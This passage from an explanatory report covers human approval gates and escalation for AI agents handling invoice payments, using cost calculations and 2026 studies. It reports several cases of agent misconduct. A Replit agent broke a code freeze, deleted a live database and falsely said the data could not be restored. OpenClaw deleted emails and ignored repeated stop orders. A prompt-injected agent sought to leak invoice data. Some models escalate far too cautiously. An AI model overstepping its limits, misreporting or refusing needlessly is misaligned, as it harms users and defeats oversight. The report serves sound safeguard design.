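The $400 loss is an average, and some errors would lose far more. If an error would lose the whole of a $40,000 payment, the threshold falls to 2 / (0.6 × 40,000), or about 0.008%, which is one error in 12,000 payments. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below this, the company would need about 36,000 comparable payments without a single error. Few companies will ever have such a record, so a fixed rule should send large payments to a person, however confident the agent is.

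A short trial can also give a badly wrong average. Suppose that of every 200 errors, 199 cost $200 each and one costs $40,000. The average is still about $400, but half the total loss comes from a single error. With about 200 errors a month, the invented department would see no large loss in roughly 37% of months. If it ran its trial in one of those months, it would estimate the average loss at $200 and double its threshold to 1.67%.

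Estimating the loss for each invoice is safer. At an error rate of 0.5%, a review is worth the cost when the likely loss from an error exceeds 2 / (0.6 × 0.005), or about $667. The department can use this figure to set its amount limit for ordinary invoices instead of picking a round number. The limit on the invoice total can be higher than $667 because an error rarely loses the full amount, except when the money couldn't be recovered, as in a payment to a fraudster's account.

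The formula also treats one $40,000 loss as equal to a hundred $400 losses. A small company that couldn't absorb the large loss should set a stricter limit than the formula gives. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

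### Asking too little and asking too much

A company could describe these costs in the prompt and let the agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each prompt included a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached the same rate at 91%. Two other models were so cautious that the trend in their escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy.

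The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, so the models should escalate when their accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both changes, from 62% to 79%. Since the prompt contained both the accuracy and the costs, one line of code could have made all these decisions correctly. If a department knows the error rate for a type of invoice, it should do this calculation in code.

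Code can't detect every gap in a request, though, so the agent also needs to judge when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts missing or unclear. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the missing or unclear facts.

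Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had complete information. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5–39%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it found only 61% of the gaps, and only 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% of the gaps.

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, penalises asking too few questions as well as too many. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Timing also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had to ask before seeing the database, instead of 61%. An agent should therefore be able to ask mid-job, after it has looked at the records.

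Newer models still ask poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out part of what they want. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. Instructions made a large difference on tasks that involved taking action. Agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% where the user told them to go ahead.

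Asking unnecessary questions is also a failure, even if it looks cautious. If the hypothetical agent escalated every ordinary invoice, the reviews would take 283 hours and lose $6,800 a month. The extra work might also make reviewers less careful with the exceptions. If they caught only 40% of the errors there instead of 60%, another $12,600 a month in errors would get through.

A department should count both the escalations the agent missed and those it didn't need to make. An approval that policy requires is still necessary even if the manager always agrees. But if clerks keep answering the same question the same way, the department can turn their answer into a rule. Oracle suggests that a high escalation rate may also point to poor input checks, imprecise searches or a badly chosen boundary for the automation.

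### What an escalation message should contain

A person who receives an escalation should be able to decide without reconstructing the whole case. If the agent says only that it "could not process the invoice", the clerk has to do all the work. Oracle gives the example of an agent that finds two active suppliers with the same name and asks which supplier number is right, a question the clerk can answer in seconds.

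*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what each request should state, including who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, why software can't decide, what is on hold and what will restart it. Applied to the invented monitor invoice, after the supplier has disputed the count, the message might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| To | Head of accounts payable |
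| Question | Should we accept the supplier's count of 50 monitors or keep to the warehouse's count of 48? |
| Evidence | The order and invoice show 50. The goods receipt shows 48, and a search found no second receipt. The supplier has sent a delivery note for 50 with a warehouse signature. |
| Why you | The documents conflict, and our rules leave disputed counts to you. |
| Options | 50: the warehouse corrects its receipt and we pay $9,000. 48: we pay $8,640 and ask for a $360 credit note. |
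| Current state | The invoice is on hold with code QTY. We have not posted or paid anything. |
| Deadline | Thursday, 3 p.m., in time for Friday's payment run |
| If nobody answers | The invoice stays on hold and misses Friday's run. The question goes to the finance manager on Friday morning. |

The evidence should link to the original documents, because the agent may have misread one of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also calls for a recommended action, which is useful when the evidence favours one option but here might only steer the reader towards a guess.

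The last row matters because people go on holiday and overlook messages. If nobody replies, the agent should default to the choice that is easiest to reverse, which for a payment usually means waiting. It should never treat the lack of a reply as approval to pay. Waiting can still incur a late fee or lose an early-payment discount, so the question needs a second recipient as well as a deadline.

Once someone answers, the agent should resume at the step the answer affects. If the head of accounts payable accepts 50, the agent waits for the corrected goods receipt and repeats the match before it posts the invoice. It should not restart the whole case, because that could send the supplier a second message about the missing monitors.

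## Where to place approval gates and what an approval must fix

An approval gate, unlike an escalation, applies when the agent has an answer and is ready to act on it. The hypothetical department calculated that its 1,500 monthly exceptions and its largest payments are worth reviewing. It still has to decide at which step to review them and exactly what the approver agrees to.

### What an approval is for

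An approver may notice a mistake that the agent missed, such as a bill for 50 monitors when the warehouse received 48. She may also have authority that the agent lacks, as the procurement department had over the $45,000 consulting invoice in *TRACE*. Waiting for her answer delays an irreversible step, so a credit note or a warning from the supplier can still arrive in time. Her approval also makes clear who is responsible for the payment.

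Some of these benefits depend on her attention more than others do. Suppose she has so many requests that she pays less attention and approves each one within seconds, which is known as approval fatigue.

| Purpose | If the approver doesn't read the request | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A second judgement | Lost | Fewer requests, and record checks in code |
| Authority | Remains on paper, since the right person has consented | Software that checks the approver's role and limit |
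| A pause | Shrinks to a few seconds | A fixed release time |
| A named person | Remains, since the record shows who approved | A saved copy of what the approver saw |

If the department's reviewers caught none of the errors instead of 60%, reviewing the exceptions would still cost $3,000 a month and save nothing. A company that mainly wants a pause can spend less by holding every payment until the next afternoon. Naming a responsible person also means little if the screen didn't show her an important fact, such as the bank account, because she can't fairly answer for something she never saw.

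### Actions, plans, batches and samples

The company can require approval of each consequential action, of the agent's plan, or of a batch of payments. It can also review a sample of actions after the agent has taken them. The table compares these options for the invented department's 1,500 exceptions. It assumes three consequential actions per exception (a message to the supplier, a posting and a payment) and two minutes per review, or 30 seconds per payment in a batch.

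| What a person reviews | Delay | Cost per month | Errors it can stop | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Three waits per case | $9,000 | A wrong message, amount or account | Actions that look right separately but do harm together |
| The plan | One wait at the start | $3,000 | A wrong approach, such as paying a disputed invoice in full | Wrong values that the agent finds or enters later |
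| A batch | Until the next payment run | $750 | Duplicates and unusual totals | Errors that show only in the documents |
| A 10% sample, afterwards | None | $300 | Repeats of a fault that the sample reveals | Any error before the review, and most of those outside the sample |

Three approvals per case are worth their cost only if they catch more errors than one. If they catch no more, the monthly gain from reviewing exceptions falls from $34,800 to $28,800. The cheaper design has one approval gate, placed after the agent has settled all the values and before the first step that is hard to undo. For an invoice, one approval can cover both posting and payment if it fixes the details of both and software checks them again before the payment goes out.

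Plan approval suits long jobs in which most steps are harmless. The plan needs limits as well as steps, for example "find the missing receipt, then pay no more than $9,000 to the account on file". The agent must request approval again before going beyond those limits.

Sampling suits the ordinary invoices, because reviewing every one loses money. A 5% sample of the 8,500 would take 14 hours and cost $850. At the usual error rate, it would contain about two errors, and the reviewer would find one. If a supplier's new invoice layout pushed the error rate up to 5%, the sample would contain about 21 errors and the reviewer would find 13, a clear sign that something had changed. But by then the company would have paid the wrong amounts.

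### Why "ask first" is not a gate

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days, by SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change. The agent had kept changing code during freezes despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

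When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had violated instructions not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025). This reply is only more text from the model, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, writing that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

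The agent could delete the data because the development version of the app used the same database as the live one. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's system had no way to enforce it. The agent also generated a false statement that nobody could restore the data, which nearly stopped SaaStr from recovering it. Replit then separated the two databases and confined the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

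The second case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her posts about it on his blog (Willison, 2026). She told OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction in the process and began deleting emails.

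In her screenshot, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it three times in the next three minutes to stop. The agent carries on, and one of its commands is meant to delete everything older than 15 February that isn't on a list to keep. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she ended its processes. She didn't say in her posts how many e-mails she lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, but in a summary it labels as AI-generated.

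In both cases the agent could delete the data without anyone's consent, and only a sentence in the conversation told it to wait. A more obedient model might have prevented Lemkin's loss, but Yue's agent no longer had the instruction to obey. Yue's messages telling it to stop were also only text in the conversation, so the agent could delete the data despite them.

Agents usually respect a refusal. In tests reported in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), they carried out none of the 300 actions they had been denied approval for. But zero in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, there would be about 15 unapproved actions a month if the invented department refused all 1,500 exceptions. Telling the agent to wait for approval is still useful, because it will waste less time on calls that the software refuses, but the gate has to work even if the agent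 ignores the instruction.

### What a sound gate holds fixed

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a gate of this kind for any action that software can't undo. Applied to the monitor payment, it works as follows:

1. A small separate program holds the login for the bank. The agent can propose a payment but has no means of making one.
2. The program saves the proposed payment and the evidence that the approver will see. It also calculates a hash of the payment, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
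3. When the approver decides, the program adds the decision to a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The entry contains the hash, the evidence, the approver's identity and the version of the company's policy.
4. Just before paying, the program compares the payment with the ledger entry. It refuses to pay if a detail differs, if the approval came under another version of the policy, or if it has already used the approval.

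A log entry such as "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify which payment she approved or under which rules. Each approval should also have an expiry time, so that a forgotten one can't release a payment months later.

Banks already tie a customer's approval to the details of the payment. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) explains that PSD2, the European payment directive, requires the amount and payee to be shown throughout an online payment, and that the authorisation is valid only for those details. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers, calls a related principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It recommends checking the details with an external device or program, because the user's computer may not be secure. According to PYMNTS, finance chiefs are now moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the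 exact amount, recipient and account.

For an invoice, the approval should also fix the invoice number and the currency. It should leave out free text such as the payment description, so that correcting a spelling mistake doesn't require a new review.

A gate protects only the routes that pass through it. If the agent can also pay with a company card or issue a refund, it can move money without reaching the gate on bank transfers. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the program therefore checks the planned workflow for any route to the action that has no gate or the wrong kind. Different routes may need different gates. An invoice over $25,000, for example, may need more than a clerk's approval. The program also checks which route the case took, using the system's records and never the agent's description.

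The design allows a program to reuse an earlier approval only if the same policy applies, the case is equivalent, and the first approver still has the necessary authority. A monthly rent payment might qualify. Defining "equivalent" too loosely is dangerous. If the company's comparison leaves out the account number, last month's approval could release this month's rent to a stranger's account.

The evidence so far shows only that the design can work. In a test on artificial workflows, the checker accepted the sound ones and rejected those with a missing gate, the wrong gate or an unprotected route. The researchers also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In the translation data, they used the ledger to trace extra disagreement with past decisions to a single rule for skipping review. None of the data came from finance,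 and nobody compared the design with an approval system in daily use. The design also fails if the agent can reach the login, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically leave the user's credentials within the agent's reach.

### A payment whose bank details change

Here is how the choice of gate affects the invented department's payment for the monitors:

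| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent requests a payment of $9,000 to the supplier's account ending in 2210 |
| Monday, 10:20 | The finance manager approves it; the approval expires on Thursday at 5 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 9:15 | Someone changes the account in the supplier's record to one ending in 7735 |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | The payment run starts |

If the approval is only a tick beside the invoice, the payment program reads the account from the supplier's record and sends $9,000 to account 7735. The books show that the finance manager approved the payment, although she never saw that account.

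If the program instead saves the approved payment and carries it out unchanged, the money goes to 2210. This prevents the theft if a fraudster changed the record. But if the supplier really has changed banks, the old account may be closed, and the invoice may become overdue while the money is being returned.

A sound gate compares the approved account with the one now on record. Here they differ, so the program cancels the approval and holds the payment. The finance manager receives a new request that shows both accounts, who made the change and when. Before she decides, a clerk calls the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the change. If the supplier confirms the new account, 7735, the manager approves a payment to it. Otherwise the clerk restores the old account and investigates.

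The program should pay with the details it has just compared and not read the record again, because the record could change after the comparison. At worst, the money then goes to the account that the finance manager approved.

If the payment run moves to Friday, the approval will have expired and the program will have to request a new one. The expiry time should therefore fall after the next scheduled run, so that the finance manager doesn't have to approve the same payments twice.

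This protection fails if the fraudulent change comes before the approval. If someone had entered account 7735 the previous Friday, the agent would have proposed it, the finance manager might have approved it, and the gate would then have enforced payment to that account. Each approval request should therefore flag recent changes to bank details. The company should also require someone other than the requester to approve the change itself.

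### When each step looks harmless

An exact description of the next action may still leave out what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note divert the agent, and it then asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv.

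The request looks fine because the auditor is the right recipient and the agent is supposed to send a report. To judge it properly, the approver would have to know where the file's contents came from. A gate that fixes the file and the recipient would only ensure that the approved file reached the approved auditor.

The paper proposes recording what each tool did and which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's own account. Software then uses this record to work out the combined effect of the pending action and compare it with the user's original instruction. The approver might then read "this file contains 240 individual invoices; you allowed totals only". The paper warns that such a summary brings its own risks, such as that the approver could trust a wrong or incomplete summary and not open the file.

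Researchers are still working on how to connect an approval with what the software then does. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites several other papers on this from the same year, including one in which Yang Wang calls failures of this connection in coding agents "approval laundering".

### Four answers to a request

An approver may do more than say yes or no, and she may not answer at all. The software needs a fixed response to each case:

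| Answer | What happens to the $9,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Approval | The program pays once with the approved details and marks the approval as used |
| Rejection | The program closes the request and saves the reason; the agent can't submit the same payment again unless the order, receipt or invoice has changed |
| Edit | The approver lowers the amount to $8,640; the program saves the original, the change and the result, and will pay only the edited version |
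| Silence | The program pays nothing, and the request goes to the next approver when it expires |

Edits to a request need a separate check, because otherwise a manager who may approve up to $10,000 could open a $9,000 request and raise it to $90,000.

A valid approval also doesn't guarantee that the payment succeeds. If the bank fails to respond, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the program retry with an idempotency key calculated from the approval record, so that every attempt under one approval uses the same key. If the program finds a payment with no matching record, it should block further payment of that invoice until a person reviews it.

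Agents sometimes fail to finish approved work. In the larger set of tests in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, they left 68 of 3,300 approved actions unfinished, 44 of them with GPT-6.1-Sol. In one case, that model carried out a cancellation but asked again about a second action the user had already approved. In another, it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. Some of the unfinished cases were reasonable, such as when the model noticed a price difference and asked for confirmation.

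At that rate, about 31 of the invented department's 1,500 monthly exceptions would stay unfinished after approval. The program that holds the approvals should therefore keep a list of approved actions that haven't happened yet and alert a clerk before they become overdue. If the program makes the payment itself, as in the design above, the agent can't leave it undone.

### How often published workflows include a gate

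*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a workflow platform. It traced each path from a language model's output to an action in an outside service, such as sending an e-mail or updating a database.

| Path from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
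| Through conditions or checks in software | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No such path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Excluding the last two groups, 3.9% of templates had a person between the model and an outside action. These are published examples, often made as tutorials or starting points, and a company may add approvals before using one. Many also do low-stakes work. The most common task is writing text, such as e-mail drafts and social media posts. A Slack message to a colleague counts as an outside action.

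The method could undercount or overcount approvals. The researchers counted an approval only if they found a dedicated approval block or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval", so they may have missed gates with unusual names. They counted a template as having human approval if even one of its paths did, though another path might have bypassed the approval. A template can also keep a person in control without a gate. One of their examples saves its replies as Gmail drafts, which go out only when someone presses "send".

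One template for tracking invoices shows how the placement of an approval gate can let errors through. A language model extracts the supplier and amounts from a scanned invoice. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with earlier invoices in a database. Only ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack, who can mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't fully compare the extracted values with the original document. If the model extracts $900 instead of $9,000 and the result looks like a normal new invoice, a person may never review it.

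### What the platforms provide

Many platforms let a developer pause an agent before an action, but they differ in what the approval covers.

| Platform | Where it pauses | What the approver decides on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workflows | At a step the developer chooses, for months if necessary | Whether the waiting job continues |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | Before any tool the developer has marked | One saved tool call with its exact values |
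| Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT Workspace | Before a tool call | Whether the call may run |
| GitHub branch protection | Before a code change enters a protected version | One particular state of the change |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Before an action | A simple confirmation, or control passes to a person who can change the values |
| LangChain | Before tool calls that the developer's policy selects | Approve, edit or reject |
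| n8n | At an approval step, for example in Slack or e-mail | The developer sets what follows each answer |

Bindschaedler and colleagues, who are promoting their own design, criticise Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace for producing no approval record that a later program could check. They say GitHub ties the approval to the code change but doesn't save the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the policy.

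One n8n template that Tang and colleagues studied handles unanswered approval requests well. It sends the request by Slack or e-mail and has separate branches for approval, rejection and no reply. The no-reply branch goes to a manager. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes similar sample code that sends a reminder after four hours and messages a manager after 24. Another sample, for payments that need two approvers, refuses a second approval from the same user name.

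After an approval, Code Mode reuses the logged results of earlier calls, so on Wednesday it still uses the bank account details it looked up on Monday. In the monitor example, it would pay the old account unless the developer added a new check against the supplier's record.

Developers should also read the sample code before they copy it. A finance department would have to change four things in Cloudflare's expense example before using it for real payments. The list of pending approvals shows every amount as $0 until the developer fills in the real one, and the approval button records every approver as "admin". The sample audit table stores who decided, when and why, but not the amount or the recipient. It also accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so an expired request leaves no entry.

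## How well human reviewers catch errors

An approval gate stops a wrong payment only if the reviewer notices the mistake. The invented department assumes its reviewers catch 60% of errors. In recent experiments, people supervising agents caught between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they were asked to approve. The results varied this much partly because the experiments differed in how many requests people answered, how rare the bad ones were and what the screen showed.

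### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the agent wrongly reports that the quantities match, a clerk may glance at the goods receipt, expecting a match, and miss the difference. This can happen with the first request of the day, whereas approval fatigue develops as she reviews more requests.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in a 1983 paper. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace their concern to Bainbridge's paper and argue that agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and they describe some of the evidence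 on agents as early.

Rare errors are a particular problem. In the invented department, about one exception in ten contains an error, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on each would come across one every 19 minutes. Only one ordinary invoice in 200 contains an error, so a clerk checking those at the same pace would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, on average, to reach one. A day without a catch therefore wouldn't show whether she was checking carefully.

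### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had risen to 97% by August, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggested that many users were approving by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with.

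An approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's attention, because most requests deserve approval. Suppose the invented department's reviewers never rejected a correct invoice. One who caught every error would approve 89.5% of the exceptions, one who caught 60% of the errors would approve 93.7%, and one who read nothing would approve 100%. If they reviewed all 10,000 invoices, the rates would be 98%, 98.8% and 100%, which would make the reviewers hard to tell apart.

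Measuring reviewers' attention requires inserting an error and seeing who spots it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

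Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, the experiment resembles work in a finance department more closely than most experiments do, because the bad request was rare and the testers had other work to do.

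### Whether reviewers relax over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

The reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents' code may have improved. All the main agents in the study received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. They took the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, but better code would also need fewer comments. A stronger argument for habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, while the calendar date made little difference. If better code were the whole explanation, the date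 should have mattered more. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

People also admit to paying less attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

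| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

These are self-reports, and the researchers suspect that they understate the share of people who became less careful. Describing what happens three hours before a deadline, one interviewee said, "I'm not going to read anything."

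Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect habit or time pressure. For the same reason, before a department turns its clerks' usual answer into a fixed rule, it should recheck a sample of the cases where they gave that answer.

### Standing rules that end in another question

A company might try to avoid fatigue by having people decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

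One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another group, a language model had allowed eight harmless actions in advance and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the group to decide. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

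| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

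The rules blocked so few excessive actions because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 excessive actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them.

The three approval rates in the last row of the table cover different sets of requests, so they don't show that writing rules makes people careless. The first two groups had to decide on all seven excessive actions, but people with standing rules decided only on the actions they had marked "ask". Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading her messages could choose "never", and the software would then block that action without asking her. Her refusal would not count in the approval rate, so the rate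 rises even if nobody has become more lenient.

However, this selection can explain only part of the gap. If the people with standing rules had been as strict as those who approved every action, they would have accepted about 99 of the 245 excessive actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 requests, the approval rate would have been about 50%, well below 66.8%. Writing the rules may have made people more lenient, but so may seeing fewer requests, and a group of 35 may have been more lenient by chance. Nineteen of the 35 joined after random assignment had ended, though the difference in blocking was slightly larger without them. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it supports a conclusion about the whole design but not about the effect of writing rules.

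An approval in this test was not always a mistake. Nearly everyone agreed when the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the test counted as excessive because nobody had asked for the call. Whether to approve an invoice with the wrong bank account is less a matter of preference.

A finance department that chooses "ask" postpones a decision. In the simulated day, every attempt to read private information was excessive, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They did not know which requests to expect. A company often does, so it can decide in advance that no payment goes to a new bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The reviewer then has one less judgement to make under pressure.

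### How much review the department can use

If reviewers catch the same share of errors however many invoices they review, reviewing all 10,000 invoices takes 333 hours a month and leaves 80 of the 200 errors. Reviewing only the 1,500 exceptions takes 50 hours and leaves about 106. Reviewing every invoice therefore catches about 26 more errors for 283 more hours of work.

But the catch rate is unlikely to stay the same. With 21 working days in the month, reviewing everything means 476 invoices a day, or 238 each for two people. Reviewing the exceptions means 71 a day. The table adds the cost of the reviews, at $2 each, to the $400 average loss from each error that remains:

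| What people review | Catch rate | Hours | Errors left | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 200 | $80,000 |
| Exceptions | 60% | 50 | 106 | $45,200 |
| Exceptions | 40% | 50 | 137 | $57,800 |
| Everything | 60% | 333 | 80 | $52,000 |
| Everything | 40% | 333 | 120 | $68,000 |
| Everything | 18% | 333 | 164 | $85,600 |

If reviewing everything lowers the catch rate below about 47%, the department is left with more errors than if it reviewed only the exceptions with a 60% catch rate. Below 25%, it would save money by reviewing nothing. The last row assumes that the catch rate falls by the same proportion as in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%. Checking an invoice takes longer than answering a coding prompt, so the department should not expect the same decline, but it has good reason to check whether its own catch rate falls.

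Reviewing the exceptions pays for itself if reviewers catch at least 4.8% of the errors in them. Reviewing the ordinary invoices loses money even at a 60% catch rate.

If the department has another 50 hours, it should consider a second review of the exceptions. The first reviewer misses 63 errors there. A second reviewer who also caught 60% would find 38 of them, more than a reviewer would find by spending 283 hours checking all the ordinary invoices. In practice she would probably find fewer, since the remaining errors are harder to catch, and fewer still if she could see that a colleague had already approved the invoice. But the second review would be worth its $3,000 even if she found only 12% of the 63 errors.

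All of this depends on the assumed 60%. The participants in these studies were online testers, volunteers and software developers. An accounts clerk who has handled the same suppliers for years may do better, or may trust those suppliers too much, so the department has to measure its own rate.

### Showing the effect instead of the command

Some requests don't give even an attentive reviewer enough information to judge them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports in which coding agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape a stream of requests, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but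 approving it runs whatever code the file contains. People are more likely to post about problems than about uneventful use, so these counts are a poor guide to how often approvals fail.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on provisional copies and showing the user which files it changed before the changes become final. Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed provisional, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These results do not show how many harmful changes a person would catch in the final list.

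*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* does test people. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instruction. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
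| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. That arrangement also saved about five seconds per decision. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people missed 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. Half of the requests were bad, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a clerk would be during ordinary work.

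In accounts payable, the screen could read "Pays $9,000 to account 7735, which replaced account 2210 yesterday; the warehouse has received 48 of the 50 monitors". This is far easier to judge than an invoice number with an "approve" button. Software should build the sentence from the company's records rather than the agent's description, but it can also miss things. In a separate test, the monitor behind the study's effect statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have reached the reviewer without a warning.

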